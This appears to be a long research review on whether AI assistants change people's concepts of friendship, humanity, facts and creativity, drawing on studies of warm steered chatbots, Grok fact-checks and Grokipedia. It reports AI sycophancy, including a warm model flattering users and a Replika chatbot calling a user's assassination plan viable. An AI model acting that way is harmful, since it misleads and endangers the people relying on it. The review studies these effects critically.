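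In the podcast data, which cover years, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, but "delve" declined after mid-2024 and fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then "delve" was known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot, which would mean people can undo an influence once they notice it.

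Even a shift that fades within the hour can affect how developers judge an assistant. If an app asks Ruth for a rating at the end of a conversation, her priorities may still be shifted when she answers. If she talks to the assistant every evening, the shift may return each time. None of these experiments followed people through repeated use, although other researchers have studied a month of exposure to relationship-seeking AI, meaning assistants that show warmth and personal interest to build a bond.

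### Why a shifted answer is not yet a shifted category

Someone who starts to say "mug" instead of "cup" has changed a word but still groups the same objects together. Likewise, Rahman's participants gave more importance to achievement, but nothing suggests that they began to count different things as achievements. A large and lasting change in priorities could alter a category, but this one was modest and had disappeared by the next task.

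Attitudes are harder to interpret. A participant who came to think worse of social media may have applied her old idea of what is good for society to arguments that were new to her. Or she may have begun to judge by different criteria, such as loneliness instead of access to news. Her survey answer would be the same in either case.

More precise measures of opinion do not solve this problem. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which a person changes sides, from a belief shift, in which she becomes more or less convinced. In its experiment with 304 people, detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Both measures record how far someone accepts a statement, so neither can detect a change in how she understands it.

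The title of Teng's study refers to moral values, but the results look more like changed opinions about particular cases. If participants had come to mean something else by "immoral", or had begun to use the scale differently, their ratings of the other four scenarios should probably have moved too. This is not conclusive, because the chatbot pushed some participants in both directions and the effects could have cancelled out. Participants' ratings of how severely each wrongdoer should be punished changed only inconsistently. Teng and colleagues point out that their prompt targeted immorality and not punishment. Still, if participants had moved an act into the category of serious wrongs, they would probably also have wanted it punished more severely.

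The experiment with faces comes closest to showing a change of category, since participants sorted ambiguous faces differently. But they may only have moved the cut-off between sad and happy, like the students who began to call more dots blue.

Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 percent of the pictures, well above their share of the profession. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had given them a definition of the job, so the criteria for being a financial manager presumably stayed the same. The participants' belief about who usually meets those criteria changed, and that belief is part of their conception of a financial manager.

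Changes like these could still lead to a new category over time. Ruth might hear assistants called "friends", give availability slightly more weight each evening, and eventually stop asking whether a friend can need her. Researchers could test this by running one of these experiments for longer and asking participants to sort people into categories.

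## What counts as a friend, a mind and a human being

People probably need weeks to change their idea of a friend, so an experiment on this has to keep them talking to an assistant for that long. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants were recruited to match the census in age, gender and race. Some had a warm AI that joked, professed feelings and seemed to take a personal interest in them, while others had a formal, distant one.

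### Adjusting an assistant's warmth

Researchers can make an AI warm just by instructing it to be, but then a participant can ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues wanted a treatment that participants could not undo, so they altered the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Using about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, to add at one of the middle layers. If A stands for the numbers at that layer and v for the vector, the later layers receive

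A + λv

instead of A. A positive λ makes warm replies more likely, and a negative λ makes cold ones more likely. At zero, the model (Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download) behaves as its developer released it.

Each participant got one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. The researchers also chose at random whether the participant would discuss personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI would remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people used the same range of AIs in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both trials mainly compare the two positive strengths with the two negative ones. Most of the scales run from 0 to 100.

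Positive steering strengths produce models not far from those people already use. Kirk and colleagues scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at λ = 0.28.

### From tool toward friend

Every Friday, participants rated their AI on a scale from "tool" to "friend". Those with a warm AI placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" than those with a cold one, among the largest effects in the trial. Discussing personal matters added 5.7 points and memory added 3.0. On average, participants still placed their AI on the tool side of the scale.

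People therefore categorized the AI differently depending on how it behaved. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed what they require of a friend. The two groups were rating different products, and the warm AI may have come closer to what participants already wanted from a friend.

The timing supports this simpler explanation. The gap was there on the first Friday, after five conversations, and did not change significantly over the next three weeks. If participants had slowly relaxed their criteria, the gap should have grown.

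The warmer model was also more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. In tests without participants, its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. Anyone who expects a friend to tell them when they are wrong had a reason to rate the warm AI lower. Perhaps participants did not notice the sycophancy, or they don't expect friends to correct them.

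Before the trial, participants described their ideal assistant, including where it should fall between tool and friend. The researchers could have asked again at the end to see whether that ideal had changed. They could also have had participants sort descriptions of people before and after the trial.

### Why the warmest AI was not the favorite

Warmth increased how much participants saw the AI as a friend, but only up to λ = 0.5. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were also highest at that level of warmth. The ratings were lower at λ = 1.

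To describe such a curve, the researchers fitted the equation

rating = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

The terms for topic, memory and time are left out here. For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive, while b₂ and b₃ were negative. At λ = 1, all three terms count in full. At λ = 0.5, the first term is half its full size, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so the negative terms subtract much less.

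Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may not accept an AI that gushes or claims to have had a childhood. The replies were still coherent at this strength, so poor writing probably didn't cause the drop.

The curve matters for predicting how assistants will affect people's categories. The median model of 2025 is closer to the strength with the greatest effect than to either end of the range. Users' dislike of excessive warmth would limit how warm developers could make an assistant, but it would not push them back toward a neutral one.

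### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people with an addiction, for example, may pursue something they no longer much enjoy.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because they found the warm AI less engaging over time and the cold one more engaging. A developer who relies on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how engaging a warm assistant will be later. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout the month.

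Signs of wanting showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6.0 points higher with the warm AI, and it rose over the month in every group, somewhat faster where the AI was warmer. At the end, participants who had used the warm AI were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. The second trial found no such effect a month after a single session.

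Kirk and colleagues looked at individual trends and found that 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm AI instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 when people have personal conversations with a warm AI instead of discussing policy with a cold one.

Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when "finished this week" meant losing the AI for good. People may therefore have been answering a different question than on earlier Fridays. But there was also evidence from behavior. When the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, 44 percent chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a single-session trial, although the researchers did not randomly assign people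 to the two trials.

Human friends also lose their novelty while attachment deepens, but in a good friendship people usually come to feel better understood. These participants felt less understood each week, and the decline was steeper with warmer AIs. A month with a warm AI also did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Yet they rated the AI as much a friend at the end as after the first week. If being understood is part of what they mean by friendship, that rating should have dropped. They may have come to treat being understood as less important to friendship, which would be a step toward changing what they mean by "friend", or they may have repeated their first answer.

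### Seeming to have a mind and having one

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants in general seem when one interacts with them. They also asked five questions about what assistants are really like, such as whether they are actually conscious and whether they feel upset when someone insults them. Participants who had used a warm AI scored 11.0 points higher on the first question and 4.9 points higher on the other five combined. Most participants still believed that AI is not really conscious.

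The smaller effect is in some ways more striking because it concerns whether AI assistants are actually conscious, not just whether they seem so. Participants came to believe this slightly more, even about assistants they had never used. In the second trial, which had only one session, this belief hardly differed between the warm and cold groups (0.9 points, not statistically significant). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalize from one AI to all of them. However, the second trial asked the question a month after the session, so it could not distinguish an effect that had faded from no effect.

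People can also change their minds about AI without talking to an AI system. Pollak and colleagues proposed that public talk about AI affects how people classify it, and some experimental evidence now supports this. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The scripts drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complex system. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they work, another presented them as tools and explained what they are for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

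Those who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to language models than any other group. The machine and tool videos affected other attitudes, such as trust, but did not reduce the capacities people attributed to the models. This may be because most viewers already thought of language models as machines or tools. The result held in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later, where viewers of the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

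Both studies most likely show that people's beliefs about AI changed, rather than their idea of what a mind is. Such beliefs could still lead someone like Ruth to count an assistant as a friend.

### What users mean by "friend"

In *My AI Friend*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2022) interviewed 19 people who considered themselves friends with Replika, a companion chatbot, about what that friendship meant to them. The users described it in much the same terms as friendship between people, but with some differences that came from the chatbot being artificial. In particular, the friendship could be more personalized to their needs.

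That is a difference in criteria, close to the change imagined for Ruth. A friend who exists to fit your needs is nearly the opposite of one who can need something from you. But the researchers interviewed only people who already had such a friendship, and they have no record of what these people thought before. Some may have always wanted this kind of friend and chosen Replika for that reason.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. Of these, 31 percent considered their AI a friend, 53 percent did not, and 15 percent chose "it's more complicated than that". The group is broad because people qualified if they had used AI to entertain themselves.

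The 15 percent may be people who find that no existing category fits, or that several do. Of all respondents, 36 percent agreed that AI cares about their well-being, so many of the 31 percent may be applying an old criterion to this new belief.

Some of the written answers mention criteria. One respondent saw similarities with friendship but objected that AI gains no self-worth from how its user feels about it, and that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships". This respondent has used these systems and still holds Ruth's old requirement. Another praised AI for being endlessly patient and always polite, and called it "what people would be if they were more happy and adjusted and less flawed". That respondent seems to be judging people by a standard that an assistant meets better. A researcher looking for changed criteria would want to know whether the respondent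 held that standard before using an assistant.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Among those with an AI companion, almost half in Australia rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. Gallup's researchers warn against comparing these ratings directly with ratings of human friendships, because young people may expect different things from each. Expectations may also differ between Australia and Poland. Asking respondents to rate the same vignettes, or short descriptions of relationships, would help with both comparisons.

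If users keep separate expectations for AI and for people, "AI friend" may already be a narrow concept of its own. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found that views of one AI carry over to another. They surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk weekly for four weeks with a generic chatbot they had built for the study. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the chatbot began to move closer to their views of their companions. A participant's view of their own companion also strongly predicted their view of the chatbot.

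The participants seem to have had a general idea of what an AI companion is, which they soon applied to a new one. Because they all already had a companion, the study can't show how people without one would have come to see the same chatbot. It also doesn't show whether the idea extends to people.

### What makes someone human

Some researchers have asked about people's criteria directly, though for the category "human" instead of "friend". *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes work by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They noticed that people responded to news of AI's successes by talking about what it still could not do, and suspected that people were redefining what it means to be human to stay distinct from machines. They tested this in five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

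Santoro and Monin began with 20 human attributes. They thought humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, remembering things and communicating. They thought the other ten, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love, were distinctive of humans. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

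About 800 people then read an article about either an AI revolution or how remarkable trees are, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. They ran further experiments to rule out other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

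People who read about AI did not rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as any less essential to being human, which surprised the researchers. If these readers had simply started giving higher ratings in general, they would have rated logic and memory higher too. They probably gave the distinctive attributes more weight, which is a change in how they understood the category.

The change may have been brief, however. Participants answered soon after reading, and Santoro and Monin did not ask them to sort any cases. In a summary published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they note that the data come from the months before ChatGPT became widely known and wonder whether regular users still feel threatened by AI's advances. The list of attributes may also need revising. It classes "having a personality" and "having relationships" as distinctively human, but developers now sell AI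 companions that offer both. If people come to think that AI shares these attributes, they may have to rely on other attributes to distinguish humans from AI.

### When people seem less human

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dance and half saw it do parkour, and everyone read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot. Kim and McGill expected dancing to suggest feelings, and viewers did attribute more of a mind to the dancing robot (3.29 against 2.81 on a 7-point scale).

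Participants then considered three proposals that would save money or time but leave workers worse off: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with wristbands. Support was low in both groups but higher among those who had seen the robot dance (3.04 against 2.64). The two groups did not differ in their general attitude to humans or in their desire for power, so neither seems to explain the result.

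Kim and McGill explain it as assimilation. When an example comes to mind, people may include it in their picture of a category, and then their judgment of the category moves toward the example. Thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, for instance, lowers people's trust in politicians generally. Assimilation tends to happen when the example seems typical and moderate. If the example seems extreme, people keep it out of the category and use it as a point of comparison, and their judgment moves away from it. In one experiment, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

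As an invented example of how this could work for minds, suppose Ruth rates people's capacity for feeling at 9 out of 10 and her assistant's at 4. If she counts the assistant among beings with feelings and gives it a tenth of the weight, the group's average becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. She may then judge people by this lower figure and rate the assistant higher than before. If she instead thinks of the assistant as a different kind of thing, she may notice how much more people feel than it does and rate them above 9.

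A second experiment, with 451 people, tested whether a more extreme robot would reverse the effect. Half of the participants read the ordinary description of Atlas. The rest also read that it could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. All of them then rated how well statements such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" described humans in general. A higher score means that a participant saw people as less human.

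| Robot's abilities | After the dancing video | After the parkour video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The robot's dancing made people seem less human when participants read that it was ordinary, but more human when they read that it was superhuman. In a pretest, participants attributed about as much mind to the robot under either description, so the reversal probably came from whether they saw it as comparable to a person. The result also counts against the idea that people think less of humans because machines outperform them, since the superhuman robot should then have lowered their view of humans the most. In a further study, Kim and McGill found that the effect depended on emotional abilities, and that an AI with only high cognitive ability did not produce it as strongly.

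Contrast and assimilation have opposite effects because they depend on whether people see AI as belonging with humans. Readers of an article about AI's advances may see it as a rival group and emphasize what sets humans apart. Viewers of a dancing robot may see something a little like themselves, and then judge people a little more as they judge the robot. An assistant could encourage both responses, since it can ask Ruth about her day and then answer in seconds a question that would take her a week. Nobody in these experiments used such an assistant, so we can't use them to predict which response would be stronger.

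The two effects could also occur together, because the studies measured different things. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, and Kim and McGill asked to what extent people actually have human qualities. Someone could come to think both that warmth is more essential to being human and that most people have less of it. She would then hold her sister to a higher standard of warmth and also see her as less warm.

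It is uncertain how much this affects people's relationships with other people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a larger impact on their dealings with family and friends. This measure recorded only the size of the impact, not whether it was good or bad. The study also did not control how humanlike Replika seemed to each person, so people who are easily affected by conversations in general may account for some of the link.

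Even the finding of no overall effect depends on what participants expected of other people. The social health questionnaire included a question about how pleased they were with the things they do with others. A participant who came to find her friends a little mechanical, but also came to expect less of them, could give the same answer on the last day as on the first.

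## What counts as a fact

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether her sister's landlord can raise the rent halfway through a lease. A year ago she would have looked for the rule on the city's website. Now she asks her assistant, which explains in two clear paragraphs that the landlord can't. She tells her sister that she checked and it's a fact.

Ruth may just have a new belief about leases. She may also have a new source, because she now thinks the assistant is as reliable on housing law as the city. Or she may have a new standard for calling something established. She used to require that someone in a position to know had said it and that she could look up their grounds. Now a clear answer that sounds right may be enough.

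Only the new standard would change her category of a fact, because she uses the standard to sort facts from other claims. Suppose she learned that the assistant is often wrong about housing law. She would go back to the city's website if only her source had changed, but with the new standard she might keep relying on the assistant, since its answers would still be clear and sound right.

Users' ratings of accuracy can therefore rise for the same reason as Ruth's friendship score, because they have come to require less.

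### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on the social network X can check a claim in public by tagging Grok, xAI's assistant, under a post. Grok replies in the same thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed a sample of 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, just after X introduced this feature. About 80 percent of the requests were made in reply to an existing post. People asked for information in 37 percent of requests and asked Grok to verify a claim in 18 percent. Another 12.5 percent were about winning or settling a debate, and 10 percent were jokes.

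In the sample, 77 percent of users asked Grok only once, although some of them probably asked again at times the sample missed. A smaller share of repeat users' requests were for verification (15 percent, against 20 percent for one-time users), and a larger share were for debate (19 percent against 10). These figures count requests per user, so they don't show whether anyone questioned an answer or looked for a second one.

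X also has an older system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading. X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which takes time. The median helpful note appeared 21 hours after the post, whereas Grok typically answered within three minutes of a request. Only 4.9 percent of the posts people asked Grok about ever received a note, and raters found fewer than a fifth of those notes helpful. So people often asked Grok when Community Notes had produced nothing, which is a good reason to use a new source even if their standard has not changed.

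Community Notes also cannot confirm that a post is true, because X's rules prevent notes that say so from appearing under the post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 47,899 requests from early 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts people asked about, and X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either, and only 8 percent of the verdicts in a large collection of their work were "true". Someone who doubts an accurate post therefore has few places besides Grok to get confirmation that it is true.

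Sincere requests like these suggest that people still want something beyond the post to settle the matter. But only 30 percent of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 60 percent mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and 10 percent gave a verdict with no evidence.

A user who accepts an answer of this kind may be assuming that Grok has read reliable reports. This belief about a source isn't absurd, since Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent. A user who no longer cares whether any reports exist has changed their standard for what counts as a fact. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the answers, so their data can't distinguish between these two cases. They estimate that about a quarter of the requests were rhetorical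 or asked nothing.

### What Grokipedia cites

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes and revises. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared it with Wikipedia on 1,000 subjects chosen from Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles, and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. News reports made up 43.5 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 percent of Grokipedia's, while academic works made up about 27 percent and 10 percent. Grokipedia cited think tanks and campaigning organizations 2.7 times as heavily as Wikipedia did, and material such as personal blogs and social media posts 4.9 times as heavily. It also had fewer citations per 1,000 words, 21.8 against Wikipedia's 34.0.

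The gap in academic sources appeared in every subject area, but it was smallest in science and technology:

| Subject | Academic share, average Wikipedia article | Academic share, average Grokipedia article |
|---|---|---|
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Culture | 14% | under 5% |

Mehdizadeh and colleagues call this "epistemic substitution", meaning that two encyclopedias justify claims about the same subjects with different kinds of sources. They studied only the articles, not whether readers have replaced one authority with another, and they don't rank the types of source by reliability. An earlier comparison that they summarize found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. The two results may differ because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work rather than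 the website, so a scholarly book counts as academic even when the link leads to Google Books.

Of Ruth's three possible changes, this is a change of sources. A reader could move from Wikipedia to Grokipedia and still believe that a fact needs a reputable source. It is more worrying that Grokipedia cited itself 269 times across 29 of the 1,000 articles. These citations provide no independent support, but a reader who is satisfied by any footnote would not notice the difference.

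Wikipedia also lets readers see disagreement, through its edit histories and discussions, while Grokipedia presents one finished text. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that the two mostly give the same account of who did what to whom, but that they include different pages and, on some topics, differ in how much praise or conflict their wording conveys. They connect this to "epistemia", where plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. If readers made that substitution, their standard for what counts as a fact would change. However, the evidence they cite for epistemia concerns how language models arrive at judgments. They also cite findings that fluent text makes people more confident that it is reliable, but people can trust a text more without changing what they require of a fact.

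### Caring about truth and trusting machines

In *Technology and moral change*, the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2022) argue that a community values truth only if its members want true beliefs and share some process for confirming them, and that technology can affect both the desire and the process.

People trade truth off against other things they want, such as happiness and loyalty to their group. Digital technology makes it harder to tell true from false and easier to live comfortably with a false belief, which weakens the practical reasons for seeking truth. Some people may value truth more as it becomes scarcer. Danaher and Sætra mention online communities devoted to avoiding biased reasoning.

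Someone who cares less about truth has not necessarily changed their belief, source or standard. If Ruth stopped caring whether the rent rule is real, her values would have changed, but she could still mean what she always meant by "fact". The shared process for confirming beliefs is closer to a standard, but Danaher and Sætra mostly describe it as overloaded, because there is too much information to check and fake videos can defeat the usual checks. If people can't apply their standard, that doesn't mean they have adopted a new one, although they might eventually.

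Danaher and Sætra's argument about trust is mainly about sources. A visitor to a foreign city who would once have asked a tour guide now asks a phone. They think this could affect how much we trust people in general. Experts have always made mistakes, but they used to be the best source available. Once machines do better in some fields, people may begin to distrust experts even in fields where no machine is better. Something would be lost even if the machines were right, because trusting a person is also a way of respecting them.

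Danaher and Sætra present these as plausible scenarios, not predictions. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their paper, adds that technology's moral effects also depend on the concepts through which people understand it. "Checking" could be such a concept. If it came to include asking an assistant, a newspaper's unchanged rule that reporters must check their facts would require less of them than before.

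### Getting a second opinion from a chatbot

People often find out what is real by asking someone else. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) gives the example of hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner if they hear it too. Osler argues that chatbots now take part in checks like this, and that a user and a chatbot can build a false belief together.

Osler's argument starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across people and the things they use. In a well-known example, a man with Alzheimer's relies on a notebook as others rely on memory. If he relied on a chatbot instead and it invented a favorite museum for him, the error would be part of his remembering. Osler is more interested in cases where the error starts with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion that he was an assassin and planned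 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied that it was impressed and that his plan was viable. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow, and doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler thinks the chatbot served both as a notebook in which he developed his plans and as something like another person, whose agreement made them feel real.

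A chatbot is poorly placed to play that second role because it usually knows only what the user has told it. When Osler asked Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault, Claude took the story as true and offered advice.

A small calculation shows why this matters. When someone agrees with a claim, the odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

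P(agrees if true) / P(agrees if false)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her sister treated her unfairly. A friend who saw the quarrel has an 80 percent chance of saying the sister was unfair if she was, and a 20 percent chance if she wasn't. If the friend says so, the odds are multiplied by four, and Ruth should be 80 percent confident. If her assistant has a 90 percent chance of saying so in either case, its answer doesn't change the odds, and she should stay at 50 percent. Giving its answer the same weight as her friend's would wrongly raise her confidence to 80 percent.

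Even so, the user's standard may not have changed. She still thinks a second opinion helps to establish a claim, and is only mistaken about how independent this one is. Her standard would have changed if she knew the assistant would have agreed anyway and still counted its agreement as confirmation. Osler's account allows for this, because people can experience a chatbot as another person while knowing that it isn't one. But Osler's evidence is a philosophical argument and a few striking cases. In Chail's case, his psychosis makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed, and Osler herself calls it speculative that the conversations helped turn his belief into action.

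### An old standard by a new route

This can also be interpreted more reassuringly, since people have always taken most of their facts from sources they could not check themselves. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe how authority over encyclopedias has moved before, from the experts of the *Encyclopedia Britannica* to Wikipedia's volunteers. Someone who looked up a date in *Britannica* without reading the works behind the article still cared about evidence, but assumed that a competent editor had assessed it. Someone who relies on a search engine's top result may make a similar assumption, and so may Ruth when she relies on her assistant.

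The comparison is reasonable about her standard but less convincing about whether assistants meet it. A printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, and Wikipedia keeps a public record of its changes. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several assistants to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that used evolutionary biology to support ethnic nationalism. In November 2025, the version of Grok behind its default web service gave the claim about 72 out of 100. Three months later, the same version gave it 0 in 13 of 15 attempts on the web, but still gave it 75 through xAI's API. Users could not have known about the difference. People who rely on such a source may still hold their old standard even though the source fails to meet it.

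### How to measure the standard itself

Some studies come close to measuring what people require before they accept an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often users of several assistants inspected the references. They did so most with ChatGPT, but even there the rates were only about 22 percent for hovering over a reference and 12 percent for clicking on one. Users were still satisfied, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

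This could mean that they accept a fluent answer as verification, but they may only have decided that checking was not worth the trouble. In a simple model, a person checks an answer if

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is how likely they think the answer is to be right, L is what they lose by acting on a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake about the lease would cost $200 and looking up the rule takes Ruth $10 worth of time. If she thinks the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, the expected loss is $20 and she checks. At 97 percent, it is $6 and she doesn't. Her behavior changes, but her idea of what would establish the rule stays the same.

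What people tell researchers suggests that they still hold the old standard. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), chatbot users treated sources as proof, and took a displayed confidence level mainly as a reason to look at the evidence. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), who judged claims with an AI's help, said they used the evidence more than anything else and complained that it came without sources. Yet some found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even without being told where the numbers came from. People may therefore apply a looser standard than the one they say they hold.

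Experiments on persuasion also suggest that an AI needs more than fluency to change people's minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs was much less effective when researchers told it not to use evidence, but roughly as effective when they told it to be brief. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations changed what people believed without making them better at telling true from false on their own. Neither experiment tested whether people had changed their standards for what counts as a fact. No experiment that did so has been found, though one may exist.

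Such a study could use the design outlined earlier, with a holdout group and the same cases before and after several months of use. Participants would sort short cases into "established" and "not yet established". The cases would vary in whether the answer is fluent, whether it names a source the reader could look up, and whether anyone independent agrees. Each case would also state how often the person or system giving the answer has been right about similar questions.

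Some cases would involve only people. In one, a neighbor who is right nine times out of ten explains a parking rule smoothly but names no source. In another, a librarian with the same record answers haltingly but shows the page where the rule appears. If regular users of an assistant begin to count the neighbor's answer as established and the holdout group does not, the users' standard for what counts as a fact has probably changed. If the users become more accepting only of an assistant's answers, they have probably just accepted a new source.

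The researchers should ask separately whether participants would act on each answer, since acting on an unconfirmed claim is often sensible. They should also cover several topics. Danaher and Sætra cite experiments in which people's idea of truth seemed to differ between mathematical and social claims. Someone who accepts an unsourced answer about parking may still want to see the leaflet before giving a child medicine.

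## What counts as a creative work

Ruth wants to read a poem at her sister's fortieth birthday party. She gives her AI assistant her sister's name and a few facts about the terrible cars her sister has owned, and it writes sixteen lines in ten seconds. When Ruth reads them at the party, the guests laugh and her sister cries. "How creative!" says an aunt. She could mean the poem, Ruth or the assistant, a distinction she would not have needed to make a few years ago.

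### Criteria that used to come together

When Ruth's grandfather wrote birthday verses, he met at least six criteria for creative work at once. The verses were new, and the family valued them. He intended to write a poem, worked on it for several evenings, and had some skill with rhyme. He was also the author, and so responsible for what the verses said. Because these things nearly always came together, people could treat one as a sign of the rest. For example, someone who heard a good poem could assume that a person had meant to write it.

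Works made with generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, can meet some of these criteria without the others. Ruth's poem is new and the family values it, but it took almost no effort and none of her skill. She intended there to be a poem but had no particular line in mind, and it is unclear whether the poem has an author. Conversely, someone can spend forty hours refining requests for an image that nobody finds original or good.

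This conceptual disruption means people have to decide, deliberately or by habit, which criterion matters most. If Ruth used to require effort and now requires only a good result, her category of creative work has changed. Her category is the same if she only ever cared about the result and has now found a faster way to get it.

### The case for dropping intention

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires originality and value. Many philosophers add that a creator must act on conscious goals. In their best-known example, Berys Gaut imagines someone accidentally knocking over paints that spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Most of us would not call that person creative. Some philosophers also say that "creative" is a word of praise, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.

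Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, propose dropping this requirement, partly because of how people now talk. They counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in Google's collection of digitized books from 1900 to 2022 and in online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they counted "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017, and there was also a recent rise in the newspapers and magazines.

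These results, which Pearson and colleagues call suggestive, are weak evidence that the category has changed. Some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative tasks, much as "creative software" does. Neither count is adjusted for how often writers mention AI. If they mention it ten times as often and call it creative at the same rate, the count rises tenfold even though nobody has changed their mind. Both series also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of using assistants.

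The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the counts. Several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions, so they can't be mistaking it for a conscious being. People also call evolution creative. Anyone who says creativity requires intention has to dismiss all these uses as mistakes, even though the main support for that requirement was an intuition about how people use the word "creative."

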